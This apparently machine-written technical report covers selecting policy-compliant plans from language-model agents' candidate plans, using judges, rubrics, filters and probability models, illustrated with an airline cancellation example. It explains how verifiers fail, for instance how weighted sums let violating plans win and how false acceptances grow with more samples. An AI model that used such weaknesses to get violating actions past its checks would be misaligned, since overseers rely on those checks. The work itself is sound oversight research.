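# Choosing plans that comply with policy from the candidate outputs of language model agents

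## What it means to choose a compliant plan

A language model agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that let it look up records, send messages, issue refunds or change bookings. An organisation that deploys an agent usually gives it a policy, which is a set of written rules about what the agent must do, what it must never do, and which steps must come before others. Because language models sample their output, the same request can lead to a different plan on each attempt, and some of these plans may break the policy. One remedy is to have the model draft several candidate plans for the same task, check them against the policy, and carry out one that passes.

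The model that writes the plans is the generator. Whatever checks them is a verifier, and it can be either a judge or a coded check. A judge is a language model that reads a plan and decides whether it meets a criterion. A coded check is a program or logical formula, and it returns the same verdict every time for the same input. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, a survey of the field, wrote the procedure in two lines, which in slightly simplified form are

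$$P = \{p_1, \dots, p_n\} = \text{plan}(E, g), \qquad p^* = \text{select}(E, g, P)$$

where $E$ is the environment, $g$ the goal, $P$ the set of candidate plans and $p^*$ the plan that the agent will carry out. The policy appears in neither line. Most research on selection treats the best candidate as the one most likely to get the task right, and measures success accordingly. Whether the chosen plan also kept the rules is a separate question, and it needs its own number.

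### A flight to cancel

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to cancel a flight they booked 20 hours ago. Three hard rules apply. Violating a hard rule disqualifies a plan, whatever its other merits.

- Before cancelling, the agent must check that the customer has not flown any leg of the trip.
- The agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking.
- The agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before it cancels.

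There are also three soft criteria for comparing acceptable plans: a plan should settle the request now, ask at most one question, and explain the outcome. The generator drafts four plans.

- Plan A skips the check for flown legs but meets every other rule and criterion.
- Plan B obeys all the rules but asks two questions.
- Plan C asks two questions, then hands the case to a person and explains why. It never cancels anything, so it breaks no rule.
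- Plan D asks two questions and seeks confirmation only after it has cancelled the booking.

The rules simplify an airline policy written for a simulated customer-service desk in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The original has exceptions for business fares, travel insurance and flights the airline cancels, and it lets the agent hand a request over to a person only when the agent cannot deal with it. The example drops that last restriction, so Plan C complies. As in the original, the cancellation tool does not check whether the policy permits a cancellation, so calling it cancels the booking either way.

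The check for flown legs also matters, because someone who booked yesterday evening could have taken the first leg this morning. If the customer in this case has flown nothing, Plan A ends well by luck.

Separating hard requirements from soft ones makes the choice easy. The hard rules eliminate Plans A and D, and the soft criteria rank B above C because B misses one of them and C misses two. The order matters because Plan A is the best of the four on soft criteria alone. If a rubric (a list of separately judged criteria, often weighted) adds all six requirements into one score, Plan A can still be chosen.

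Someone has to decide which rules are hard. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that work in a web browser, ranks instructions by their origin. An organisation's rules are non-negotiable. A user's preferences come next and count only where they are consistent with those rules, and the instructions for the task come last. If company policy keeps new code repositories private, the agent must create a private one even when the user asks for a public one. The ranking resolves conflicts between instructions, but it does not quite match the line between hard and soft rules. Under the benchmark's scoring, an agent fails the run if it breaches any attached policy, even one that only protects a user's wish to confirm a form before the agent submits it.

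### Four things to do with a bad plan

Suppose the generator has just produced Plan A. This report is mainly about rejecting that plan and picking another candidate, here Plan B. That works only if the candidates include a compliant plan and the verifier can recognise it.

A system can instead let the agent start and block a single action. A gate, which is a verifier placed before each action, would stop the call to the cancellation tool because the agent had not first checked for flown legs. But Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, pointed out that a guard on record-changing calls detects a skipped procedure only when the agent attempts such a call, and by then the agent may have given the customer wrong instructions or taken the wrong branch, which blocking the call does not undo.

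The third option is repair, in which the verifier returns the plan with a note on what is missing and the generator revises it. Kang and colleagues' system tracks the agent's position in a workflow and reports the first step the agent has not yet satisfied. *HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a second model that checks each step of the agent's reasoning together with the previous step, flags policy violations or drift from the task, and sends back advice. Repair improves one plan, whereas selection compares several, so Huang and colleagues' survey treats refinement and multi-plan selection as separate families of methods, though a system can use both.

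The last response is abstention, in which the system submits no plan or asks a person because no candidate passed. Levy and colleagues' benchmark lets an agent answer that it does not know or is not allowed. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompting method that passes the conversation to a human when the customer's messages become unreliable. Plan C also ends with a person, but it differs from abstention because it is one of the candidates, and B is chosen over it. If the generator had produced only A and D, the system should abstain, whereas a system that must always return its top-ranked candidate would carry out A.

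### Whole plans and single steps

All this assumes that the agent has a whole plan to show before it acts. Many agents instead choose one step, look at the result and then choose the next. Huang and colleagues drew this distinction for how agents break up tasks. A plan fixed at the start stays close to the original task, but one wrong step can make it fail unless something adjusts it along the way. Step-by-step planning adapts to what the agent finds, but over a long run the agent can stray from its goal.

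A verifier that reads a whole plan can check the order of its steps, so it can catch Plan D's late confirmation before the agent carries out any of them. But it can't check facts that nobody has looked up yet, such as whether the customer has flown a leg. A verifier that works step by step has the lookup result, but may not have the steps the agent plans to take later. A conditional plan avoids some of these problems ("look up the booking; if no leg is flown, ask for confirmation; on a yes, cancel"), but gives the verifier more branches to check.

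How much order matters depends on the policy. Kang and colleagues examined three customer-service policies and reported that requirements about ordered steps made up 54.0% of the telecoms support policy, but only 4.7% of the airline policy and 3.6% of the retail policy. Procedural requirements of any kind, such as identifying the customer first, made up 67.4% of the airline policy and nearly all of the other two.

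Choosing between whole plans also has practical limits. Yao and colleagues noted that planning methods might be too slow for a customer waiting for a reply, and that a real agent gets one chance to serve that customer. The agent can draft four plans without harm, but it can't execute all four to see which turns out best when one of the steps cancels a booking.

### Measuring success

Task completion is the share of runs in which the agent did what the task called for. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation of the policy. Completion under policy, a measure that Levy and colleagues proposed, counts a run only if both hold:

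$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_{d} V_d^t = 0\Big]$$

$T$ is the number of tasks. $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completed task $t$ and 0 otherwise. $V_d^t$ is the number of violations of type $d$ on task $t$, and the bracketed term is 1 only when all of those counts are zero. For the four plans, "completed" means that the agent correctly cancels the booking, and the measures give different results.

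| Plan | Hard rule broken | Soft criteria missed | Completed | Compliant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No check for flown legs | None | Yes | No | No |
| B | None | Two questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | None | Two questions; not settled now | No | Yes | No |
| D | Confirmation came after cancelling | Two questions | Yes | No | No |
| Share | | | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The completion and compliance rates alone don't determine the rate of completion under policy. With 75% completion and 50% compliance, it could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on how much the two overlap.

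Real agents show the same gap between completing tasks and complying with policy. Levy and colleagues ran three web agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, through 375 tasks with a total of 3,057 policy constraints. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so these rates are out of date, but the reason for reporting both still applies.

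High compliance can be just as misleading on its own, because an agent that gets little done has few occasions to break a rule. When Chen and colleagues ran an agent with no safeguards on three categories of rule from the same benchmark, its compliance was between 0.876 and 0.956, but its completion under policy was only between 0.034 and 0.068. Their safeguard raised both, but completion under policy stayed below 0.1. Levy and colleagues found the smallest gap between completion (12.8%) and completion under policy (10.3%) in the weakest of their three agents, and explained that it seldom got far enough for the policies to apply.

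The remaining measure concerns reliability. Yao and colleagues defined pass^k as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 trials has a pass^1 of 0.75, a pass^2 of 15/28 or about 0.54, and a pass^4 of 15/70 or about 0.21. The older measure pass@k requires only one success among the $k$ trials rather than success in all of them, and the same agent's pass@2 is already 0.96. Best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one the verifier ranks highest, relies on pass@k because it needs only one good candidate in the pool. A customer-service desk needs something closer to pass^k. How close best-of-N comes to meeting that need depends on how well the verifier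 can tell the good candidate from the rest.

Pass^k uses the same definition of success as the underlying trials. If a trial succeeds whenever the agent completes the task, pass^8 measures how reliably the agent completes it in all eight trials, but not whether the agent complies with policy.

### How the methods developed

The basic method was developed on school arithmetic problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a model write 100 solutions to each problem, trained a second model to score them, and kept the top one. Results improved up to about 400 candidates and then declined, probably because a larger pool held more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They labelled their training solutions by final answer alone, so a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct, much as Plan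 A would. In 2023, methods such as Tree of Thoughts extended selection from finished answers to plans. In these methods, a model proposes several next steps, evaluates them and searches the resulting tree. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied language model judges systematically and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Those preferences were about which of two chatbot answers people liked better, so the agreement is weak evidence that a judge would notice a skipped check.

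Benchmarks began to include written policies in 2024, with τ-bench in June and ST-WebAgentBench in October. Researchers have since tended to make the tests stricter. Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, counted a business task as a success only if the agent passed every check declared for it. The checks can cover the actions, their order, the reply to the user and the records the agent should have left alone. Sixteen systems scored between 64.32% and 83.60%. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, described a Microsoft benchmark that applies the idea behind pass^k by requiring twenty successes in a row. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two annotators give 120 customer-service runs separate labels for task correctness and policy compliance, which earlier benchmarks had mostly combined into one score.

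### What the τ-bench family tests

Many of the studies in later sections use τ-bench or its successors. In τ-bench, one language model plays the customer, and the agent gets a set of tools and the policy document. The two converse until the customer is done. Yao and colleagues wrote the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks so that, in each, the customer's wishes and the policy together allow only one correct final state of the database. The agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly that state and the agent's messages contained the information the customer needed.

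This measures task completion and detects a policy violation only when the violation affects the records. An agent that cancels a booking the policy protects will fail, because the answer key still includes that booking. But Plans A and D produce the same records as Plan B, so all three would pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that under their own scoring, an agent might break the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still get full marks.

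The policy affects the scores, at least on airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues took the policy document away from GPT-4o, its success rate on those tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecoms domain where the customer also has tools, and the agent must talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode. It lists five kinds of success criterion that a task may use, including one that checks for particular actions in the trajectory (the record of messages, tool calls and results). The telecoms tasks use only tests of the final state, such as whether mobile service is back. These tests do not check the order of actions, although the telecoms domain has by far the most rules about it.

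An average over these tasks also combines the ability to refuse forbidden changes with the ability to make permitted ones. Kang and colleagues separated the two kinds of task. On the airline tasks, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 with no safeguard succeeded on 86.5% of those that called for a refusal and 43.3% of those that called for a permitted change. When the agent had to succeed in all four of four trials, the figures were 75.0% and 19.2%.

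Sierra, the company behind the series, released the third version, *𝜏³-Bench*, in March 2026. It added a banking domain in which the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents before it can follow them. The best model at the time succeeded on about 25% of those tasks, and on 40% when it received the right documents directly. The benchmark again scores agents by changes to the database. A companion benchmark, *τ-Voice*, uses the same kind of task in live spoken calls.

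The answer keys have also had errors. According to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page for the first version, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or wording. Some keys contradicted the policy, for example by requiring cancellations that it forbids, so an agent that obeyed the policy would have failed those tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26 tasks, and the best agent listed there completes 83.1% of them.

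## How rubric scores are turned into a choice

To choose a plan with a rubric, someone writes the criteria and gives each a weight, and the system works out which criteria apply to the task. A judge reads each candidate plan and answers every applicable criterion, usually with a yes or a no. A formula combines the answers into one score per plan, and the system uses the scores to pick a plan. Judges get some answers wrong, but even when every answer is right, the formula can give a plan that breaks the policy a higher score than one that complies.

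### The usual formula

Most rubric systems add up weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubrics in model training, gives the standard formula:

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of criteria, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A criterion that describes something a plan should avoid has a negative weight, which counts only in the numerator. The clip turns negative results into 0, so two plans with heavy penalties can tie even if one is much worse. Without negative weights, the score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight.

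The denominator of a rubric score should include only the criteria that apply. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that summarise clinical evidence, a criterion about harms appears only when the source abstract reports a harm or a second outcome, so the maximum score varies between 10 and 12 points. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of agents that build financial spreadsheets, has 93 criteria that always apply and 36 that depend on the task.

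Whether a policy rule applies can also depend on the plan. In the flight example, suppose the soft criteria have weights of 2 for settling the request now, 2 for asking at most one question and 1 for explaining the outcome, and each of the three hard rules has a weight of 1. Plan C never cancels the booking, so the rules about cancelling are never triggered. If the judge counts them as satisfied, C scores 4 out of 8. If the judge marks them "not applicable" and the formula drops them, C scores 1 out of 5.

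Counting criteria that don't apply to a plan as satisfied is better for comparing plans, because every candidate then has the same denominator. But a plan that does nothing then passes every prohibition, and only the soft criteria count against it. *EvidenceAgentBench* checks its rubric by sending the judge an empty answer, for which every criterion must come back "not met". A policy rubric would fail that check unless it listed violations as penalties.

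### When the sum picks a violator

The table shows the scores of the four plans under five ways of combining the same answers.

| How the answers are combined | A | B | C | D | Choice | Choice without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, hard weights of 1 (out of 8) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5 | A | A |
| Sum, hard weights of 3 (out of 14) | 11 | 12 | 10 | 9 | B | A |
| Hard weights of 1, but all three rules must hold to earn any of them (out of 8) | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 | B | A |
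| Sum, hard weights of 6 (out of 23) | 17 | 21 | 19 | 15 | B | C |
| Remove violators, then sum soft weights (out of 5) | Out | 3 | 1 | Out | B | C |

With hard weights of 1, Plan A loses only one point for skipping the check for flown legs and beats both compliant plans. With hard weights of 3, Plan B wins with 12 points out of 14. But if the generator hadn't produced B, A would still win with 11 points to Plan C's 10, even though C breaks no rule.

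The problem is compensation, where points for one criterion make up for points lost on another. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores the correct answer because several minor criteria together outweigh correctness. Unequal weights reduce the problem but may not remove it. In *MBABench-2.0*, finance experts set the weights, which range from 0.08% of the total for the right file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation. When all criteria apply, a spreadsheet that fails only on its final calculation still gets almost 90% of the score.

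The way a system combines criteria can matter even when the criteria stay the same, as an experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows. Researchers trained a small model on medical questions, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. Its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Grouping the training criteria without rewording them, so that a group counted only if every criterion in it was met, recovered about a third of that loss. These scores measure the quality of medical advice, not compliance with a policy, and training optimizes for a formula far more strongly than choosing among four plans does.

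The table's third row applies such grouping to the hard rules. B wins, but without B the choice is again A, because a high score on the soft criteria can still offset a low score on the group, and vice versa. Plan D has a related problem, since it earns 2 points for settling the request with a cancellation the customer had not yet confirmed. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a method that adjusts each criterion's score according to the others it depends on, so that such credit need not be counted in isolation.

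### How heavy a hard rule must be

A weighted sum can guarantee a veto if the hard weights are large enough. Let $H$ be the total weight of the hard rules, $S$ the total weight of the soft criteria, and $h$ the weight of one hard rule. The best possible plan that breaks this rule satisfies everything else and scores $H - h + S$. The worst possible compliant plan satisfies no soft criterion and scores $H$. The compliant plan is certain to win only if

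$$H > H - h + S, \quad\text{that is,}\quad h > S.$$

Each hard rule must therefore weigh more than all the soft criteria together. In the example, the soft weights add up to 5. A hard weight of 5 could produce a tie, so the smallest whole number that works is 6, as in the table's fourth row. This is an old result in optimisation. *Algorithms for Weighted Boolean Optimization* (2009) notes that a solver can represent a mandatory condition as a weighted one by giving it a weight greater than the sum of the optional weights.

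Some systems compare each plan's score with a pass mark instead of with other plans' scores. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, analyzed the case where each of several checks can veto an action by scoring it 0. A weighted sum of the scores lets some vetoed action through exactly when the pass mark is no higher than the largest total possible with one check at 0. Besanson also tried 264 combinations of weights and pass marks for three checks. The worst let the action through for 48 of the 98 sets of verdicts that should have stopped it.

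In the flight example with hard weights of 3, a plan that violates policy can score up to 11. A pass mark above 11 rejects every such plan, but also the compliant Plan C. With hard weights of 6, plans that violate policy score at most 17 and compliant plans score at least 18, so a pass mark of 18 separates them.

Even then, a plan that violates policy can score fairly high. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring how much of its score a response keeps after failing one core criterion and meeting all the others. Plan A, which fails in this way, keeps 88% with hard weights of 1, 79% with weights of 3 and 74% with weights of 6. Someone who sees only the 74% cannot tell that the plan should never run.

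The guarantee also depends on yes-or-no answers. If the judge can answer "partly" and award half credit, a doubtful plan loses only 3 points under a hard weight of 6. Plan A would then score 20 and beat Plan C's 19. Larger weights don't solve this in general, because a judge that gives a violation 99% credit deducts only 1% of the weight.

Many systems do use graded scores, often based on how much more likely the judge is to answer "yes" than "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, showed that a criterion's influence on the average score is then its weight multiplied by how much higher the judge's average score is for responses that really meet the criterion than for those that don't. If a judge separates compliant from violating plans less sharply on one rule than on the others, that rule counts for less than its weight suggests.

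Rescaling the scores to remove these differences did not help. With Mistral-7B as the judge, Fan and colleagues measured how often the scores ranked a whole group of responses correctly, with a response that satisfied more criteria always scoring higher. On one dataset, raw scores ranked 75.3% of groups correctly. Rescaling them using the true labels lowered this to 70.3%, partly because it also magnified noise. Yes-or-no answers ranked only 31.4% of groups correctly, since they produce many ties. The test counts satisfied criteria and does not distinguish hard rules from soft ones. For choosing plans, a reasonable compromise is to use yes-or-no answers for the hard rules, where a veto matters, and graded scores for the soft criteria, where ties are the bigger problem.

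### Filtering first

Filter-then-rank, the last row of the table, is a simpler way to get a veto. It removes plans that violate policy before comparing the rest on soft criteria, and it needs no special weights. This is how Plan B was chosen when the four plans first appeared. Besanson similarly considers weighted sums suitable for choosing among permissible options, but not for deciding which options are permissible.

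Several benchmarks build the filter into their scores. In *KWBench* (2026), which tests knowledge work, failing one mandatory criterion reduces the score to 0. Otherwise the score is

$$0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar i,$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the pass rates on two levels of optional criteria. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a manufacturing task in which a planned cutting path must pass a collision check before it earns anything for matching the desired shape.

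*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit slides, rejects this kind of rule because it gives 0 to attempts that made meaningful progress. That objection is fair when the score is meant to measure how far an agent got. It matters less when the score is used to decide whether to cancel a customer's booking, because a partial confirmation does not justify cancelling. A system can keep the partial score for developers and use the filter for the decision.

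**Lexicographic order** compares plans on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, much as dictionaries order words letter by letter. For three yes-or-no criteria, weights of 4, 2 and 1 give the same result, because each weight exceeds the sum of the weights below it. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) uses weights in this way for soft requirements while keeping the hard ones mandatory. The method suits a policy whose rules are explicitly ranked, but a small advantage on one criterion outweighs all advantages on less important ones. Finely graded scores almost never tie exactly, so the lower criteria rarely affect the choice unless the system rounds the scores first.

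**Pairwise comparison** avoids scores. A judge picks the better of two plans, and the system repeats this for other pairs. Four plans make six pairs. People often find it easier to compare two things than to grade one, but the results can form a loop, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which needs a further rule to break it. A comparison also does not establish that either plan is acceptable. If the pool contains only A and D, one of them wins even if neither is acceptable. It is therefore safer to use pairwise comparison after a filter than instead of one.

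When every candidate breaks a rule, lexicographic order still returns the least bad one, and a sum without a pass mark also selects a candidate that breaks a rule. Filter-then-rank leaves an empty list, which gives the system a clear signal to abstain.

Ties are easy to break once the plans that violate policy have been removed. If two compliant plans have the same soft score, the system can choose the one with fewer steps, or choose at random, without any risk to compliance. If scores are summed without filtering, a compliant plan can tie with a violating one, and a random choice between them would pick the violating plan half the time.

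Designers must decide in advance how to treat uncertain verdicts on hard rules, and they have chosen different methods. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a response 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, but lets a single partly met criterion pass. Under that rule, a "partly" on the check for flown legs would not eliminate Plan A. AgentPex, a tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026) that scores recorded agent runs, uses a weighted average but caps it at the lowest score on any critical check. A half-credit verdict would limit Plan A to 0.5, below the 0.83 that Plan C scores with hard weights of 6. In Besanson's scheme, checks can return "escalate" as well as "block", either of which stops the action, and the strictest verdict prevails. Escalating is the most cautious of these options for rules about irreversible steps, but it requires a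 person to look at more cases.

### Writing criteria a judge can answer

All of these methods depend on criteria that have a definite answer. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties of a well-formed criterion: it covers a single behaviour, does not contradict itself, can be answered from the material given to the judge, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and makes clear when it applies.

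"The agent handles the cancellation correctly and gets consent" fails most of these tests. It joins two conditions, so a "no" doesn't reveal which one failed, and "correctly" leaves the judge to guess at the rules. Three separate items work better:

- If the plan cancels a booking, an earlier step checks whether the customer has flown any leg and stops the cancellation if so.
- If the plan cancels a booking, an earlier step asks the customer for explicit confirmation and goes ahead only on a yes.
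- If the plan cancels a booking, the booking is less than 24 hours old or one of the policy's listed exceptions applies.

Each item starts with its scope, so it can't count against Plan C. The third item has to include the exceptions. The original τ-bench policy, for example, has exceptions for business fares, and a judge given only the 24-hour limit would reject a permitted cancellation. The judge also needs the booking time, the current time and the fare, which come from outside the plan. It should be able to answer "cannot tell" when it lacks these facts, because it could then only guess.

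One of the standard edits that Roy and colleagues use to repair criteria gives a score of 0 when the criterion does not apply, for example when a criterion is about code and the request involves none. This would be backwards for a hard rule, because every plan to which the rule did not apply would fail it.

It can be hard to agree on which rules should veto a plan. *KWBench* ties each mandatory criterion to a specific failure and its consequence, because people can agree that a failure is real without agreeing on the ideal output. By that standard, the check for flown legs is mandatory, since an agent that skips it could cancel a trip already under way.

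Rubric criteria need testing as well as good wording. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to write criteria that would separate good responses from bad ones and get consistent answers from different judges. This barely improved either property. Choosing criteria by how they behaved on six sample responses of varying quality worked better, but 17.8% of the chosen criteria were invalid for the task. Discarding invalid criteria before testing the rest on the samples worked best, although accuracy at picking the preferred response rose only from 48.1% to 49.9%. The equivalent test for a policy rubric is to run it on plans with known violations before relying on it.

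Qian and colleagues also tested a shortcut for long rubrics, in which the judge first picks out the categories that look suspicious and then checks only the criteria in those. If the judge wrongly skips a category, it misses every violation in it. In all six comparisons on responses with planted violations, a judge using the shortcut identified the exact set of violations less often than one that checked every criterion, by up to 7.5 percentage points.

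### Where the criteria come from

Experts can write criteria from knowledge that isn't in any example, but their time is expensive and their weights can be wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* tests weights by checking whether they rank the criteria in the same order as an expert panel does. A negative correlation between the two rankings means that the rubric tends to give more weight to criteria the panel considers less essential.

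A model can draft criteria in seconds from the request alone, or after inspecting related material such as a code repository, but the drafts leave a lot out. Qian and colleagues found that generated rubrics for medical and general questions covered between 41% and 57% of the criteria experts had written, depending on the method and the model used for matching. The generated rubrics also contained some valid criteria that the experts had missed. A draft with gaps may still be useful for ranking answers by quality, but if it omits a hard rule, it won't catch any violations of that rule.

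A third approach writes rubrics from the differences between good and bad outputs. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started with pairs of responses where the preferred one was known. A large model analysed each response on the dimensions relevant to the request, quoting the instruction and the response as evidence, and then wrote a short rubric to explain the difference. The researchers kept a rubric only if a judge using it picked the preferred response. They then trained a smaller model on 3,000 examples to write such rubrics for new pairs.

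Across three benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter judge with no rubric picked the preferred response 76.4% of the time. This rose to 79.0% with rubrics from a model trained without the contrast step, and to 85.8% with the contrast-driven rubrics. In one case, the judge without a rubric chose a long, well-formatted summary that broke off in mid-sentence. The contrast-driven rubric required the summary to be complete, and the judge changed its choice.

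Liu and colleagues call such items "hard rules", but a model wrote them after seeing both responses, whereas a policy's hard rules exist before any plan is written. If two candidate plans both skip the check for flown legs, comparing them does not help a model identify that rule.

Roy and colleagues used contrasts to build rubrics that apply across many requests, which is closer to what a policy needs. They took 1,000 pairs from each of four collections of human preferences and had a model list 5 to 15 differences per pair. Their system then merged criteria that measured the same thing. For one collection, this reduced 3,151 criteria to 711, from which the system selected 20. They compared the resulting rubrics with those from five other methods, and no method came first on all four measures: how well-formed the criteria were, how consistently judges applied them, how well they predicted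 preferences, and how well they resisted responses written to mislead the judge.

Their original selection favoured criteria on which responses often differed, even if people had no consistent preference about the difference, as with length. They then dropped such criteria, which raised the judges' accuracy at predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%. Separately, they rewrote criteria, which reduced the share of deliberately misleading responses that scored highly from 46.4% to 36.0%, with little loss of agreement between judges.

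The gain in accuracy looks smaller when the comparison is with a judge that has no rubric. Roy and colleagues tested three judges with two prompt formats each. In one of these six settings, the judge without a rubric often returned no usable answer. In the other five, adding the repaired rubric changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found a much larger gain, but it came from using a small judge and a new rubric for each pair, whereas a policy has to apply unchanged to every request.

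Both projects measured which response people preferred, not whether a plan kept to a policy or completed a task. Roy and colleagues also exclude hard policy constraints from the method's scope, because these are meant to override preferences. Contrasts are therefore a better source of soft criteria, such as how many questions customers will put up with, than of hard rules. Hard rules have to come from the policy, and if a model drafts them, someone should check the draft against the policy rule by rule.

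## What probability theory says about choosing with an imperfect judge

Real judges reject some compliant plans and accept some that violate policy. Three rates determine how much these mistakes matter. The compliance rate $p$ is the share of the generator's plans for a task that comply with policy. The true acceptance rate $t$ is the share of compliant plans that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate $f$ is the share of violating plans that it accepts.

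### The success formula

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derived an exact formula for the chance that a system submits a good candidate. For a single plan, the chance that it complies and the judge accepts it is $a = tp$, and the chance that it violates policy but the judge accepts it is $f(1-p)$. The judge therefore accepts the plan with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$.

Now suppose the system draws $N$ candidates, discards those the judge rejects and submits one of the rest at random. If the judge rejects all of them, which happens with probability $(1-s)^N$, the system abstains. Any accepted plan complies with probability $a/s$, however many others the judge accepted, so

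$$P(\text{submits a compliant plan}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

As $N$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the chance of success levels off at $a/s$, the precision ceiling, which further sampling cannot raise. The system can also stop at the first accepted plan, because later accepted plans are no more likely to comply. In Iyengar's simulations on programming contest problems, stopping early gave about the same success rate and used 5% to 25% less of the budget.

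The formula assumes that candidates are independent of each other once the task is fixed. Iyengar acknowledges that near-duplicates break this assumption. A generator that misreads the policy may write eight versions of one faulty plan. A judge that misses the fault in the first will probably miss it in the others, so generating eight such candidates is little better than generating one.

Iyengar's formula is about correct answers, and the experiments used mathematics, science questions and programming, so applying it to compliance is an interpretation. The algebra still applies because it needs only a yes-or-no property. The measured error rates don't, because a verifier that is good at spotting wrong outcomes may be bad at spotting broken rules. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions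 whose final answers were right. All the models and sampling methods they tried produced some solutions with flawed reasoning, and drawing more samples did not fix the problem. Plan A in the flight example has the same kind of fault.

### More candidates mean fewer refusals

Suppose 30% of the generator's plans comply, and the judge accepts 95% of compliant plans and 10% of violating ones. Then $a = 0.285$, $s = 0.355$, and the ceiling, $a/s$, is about 80%.

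| Candidates drawn | Submits a compliant plan | Submits a violating plan | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 64.5% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 11.5% | 41.6% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 16.3% | 17.3% |
| 8 | 77.9% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| No limit | 80.3% | 19.7% | 0% |

With no judge, the system would submit a violating plan 70% of the time, so the judge is useful. But moving from one candidate to eight nearly triples the chance of submitting a violation, because the system submits a plan more often. The judge's accuracy doesn't change, and about one in five of the plans it accepts is a violation at every value of $N$. A team that tracks only its success rate would see it climb from 28.5% to 78% and might not notice the increase in violations.

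The ceiling depends much more on $f$ than on $t$. Halving the false acceptance rate to 5% raises the ceiling to 89%, while accepting every compliant plan raises it by less than one percentage point. The ceiling also depends on how often the generator's plans comply. If only 5% do, the original judge has a ceiling of 33%, so two out of three accepted plans would violate policy.

Estimates of these rates come from labelled plans, and a small sample makes them imprecise. If a judge accepts 5 of 50 violating plans, the estimate of $f$ is 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. That uncertainty alone means the ceiling could be anywhere from 65% to 92%. Choosing a good configuration is easier than predicting its success rate, because an error that affects all the options equally doesn't change which one looks best. Iyengar used small labelled pilots to decide how many candidates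 to draw, which models to draw them from, and how often to judge them. On new tasks, the best version of the method came within 0.65 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting, whereas each fixed rule fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

### What a violation costs

Whether the extra violations are worth it depends on their cost. Let a compliant plan be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a violation $-c$. The expected value of drawing $N$ candidates is then

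$$\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)\left(\frac{a}{s} - c\,\frac{s-a}{s}\right).$$

Only the first bracket contains $N$, and it is never negative. The second bracket is positive when the penalty for a violation, $c$, is below $a/(s-a)$, which is about 4.1 in the example. More candidates always help below this threshold, but above it every additional candidate makes things worse and the best number to draw is zero. Penalizing abstention as well raises the threshold. If that penalty is half the value of a compliant plan, the system should keep drawing candidates as long as $c$ is below 6.6.

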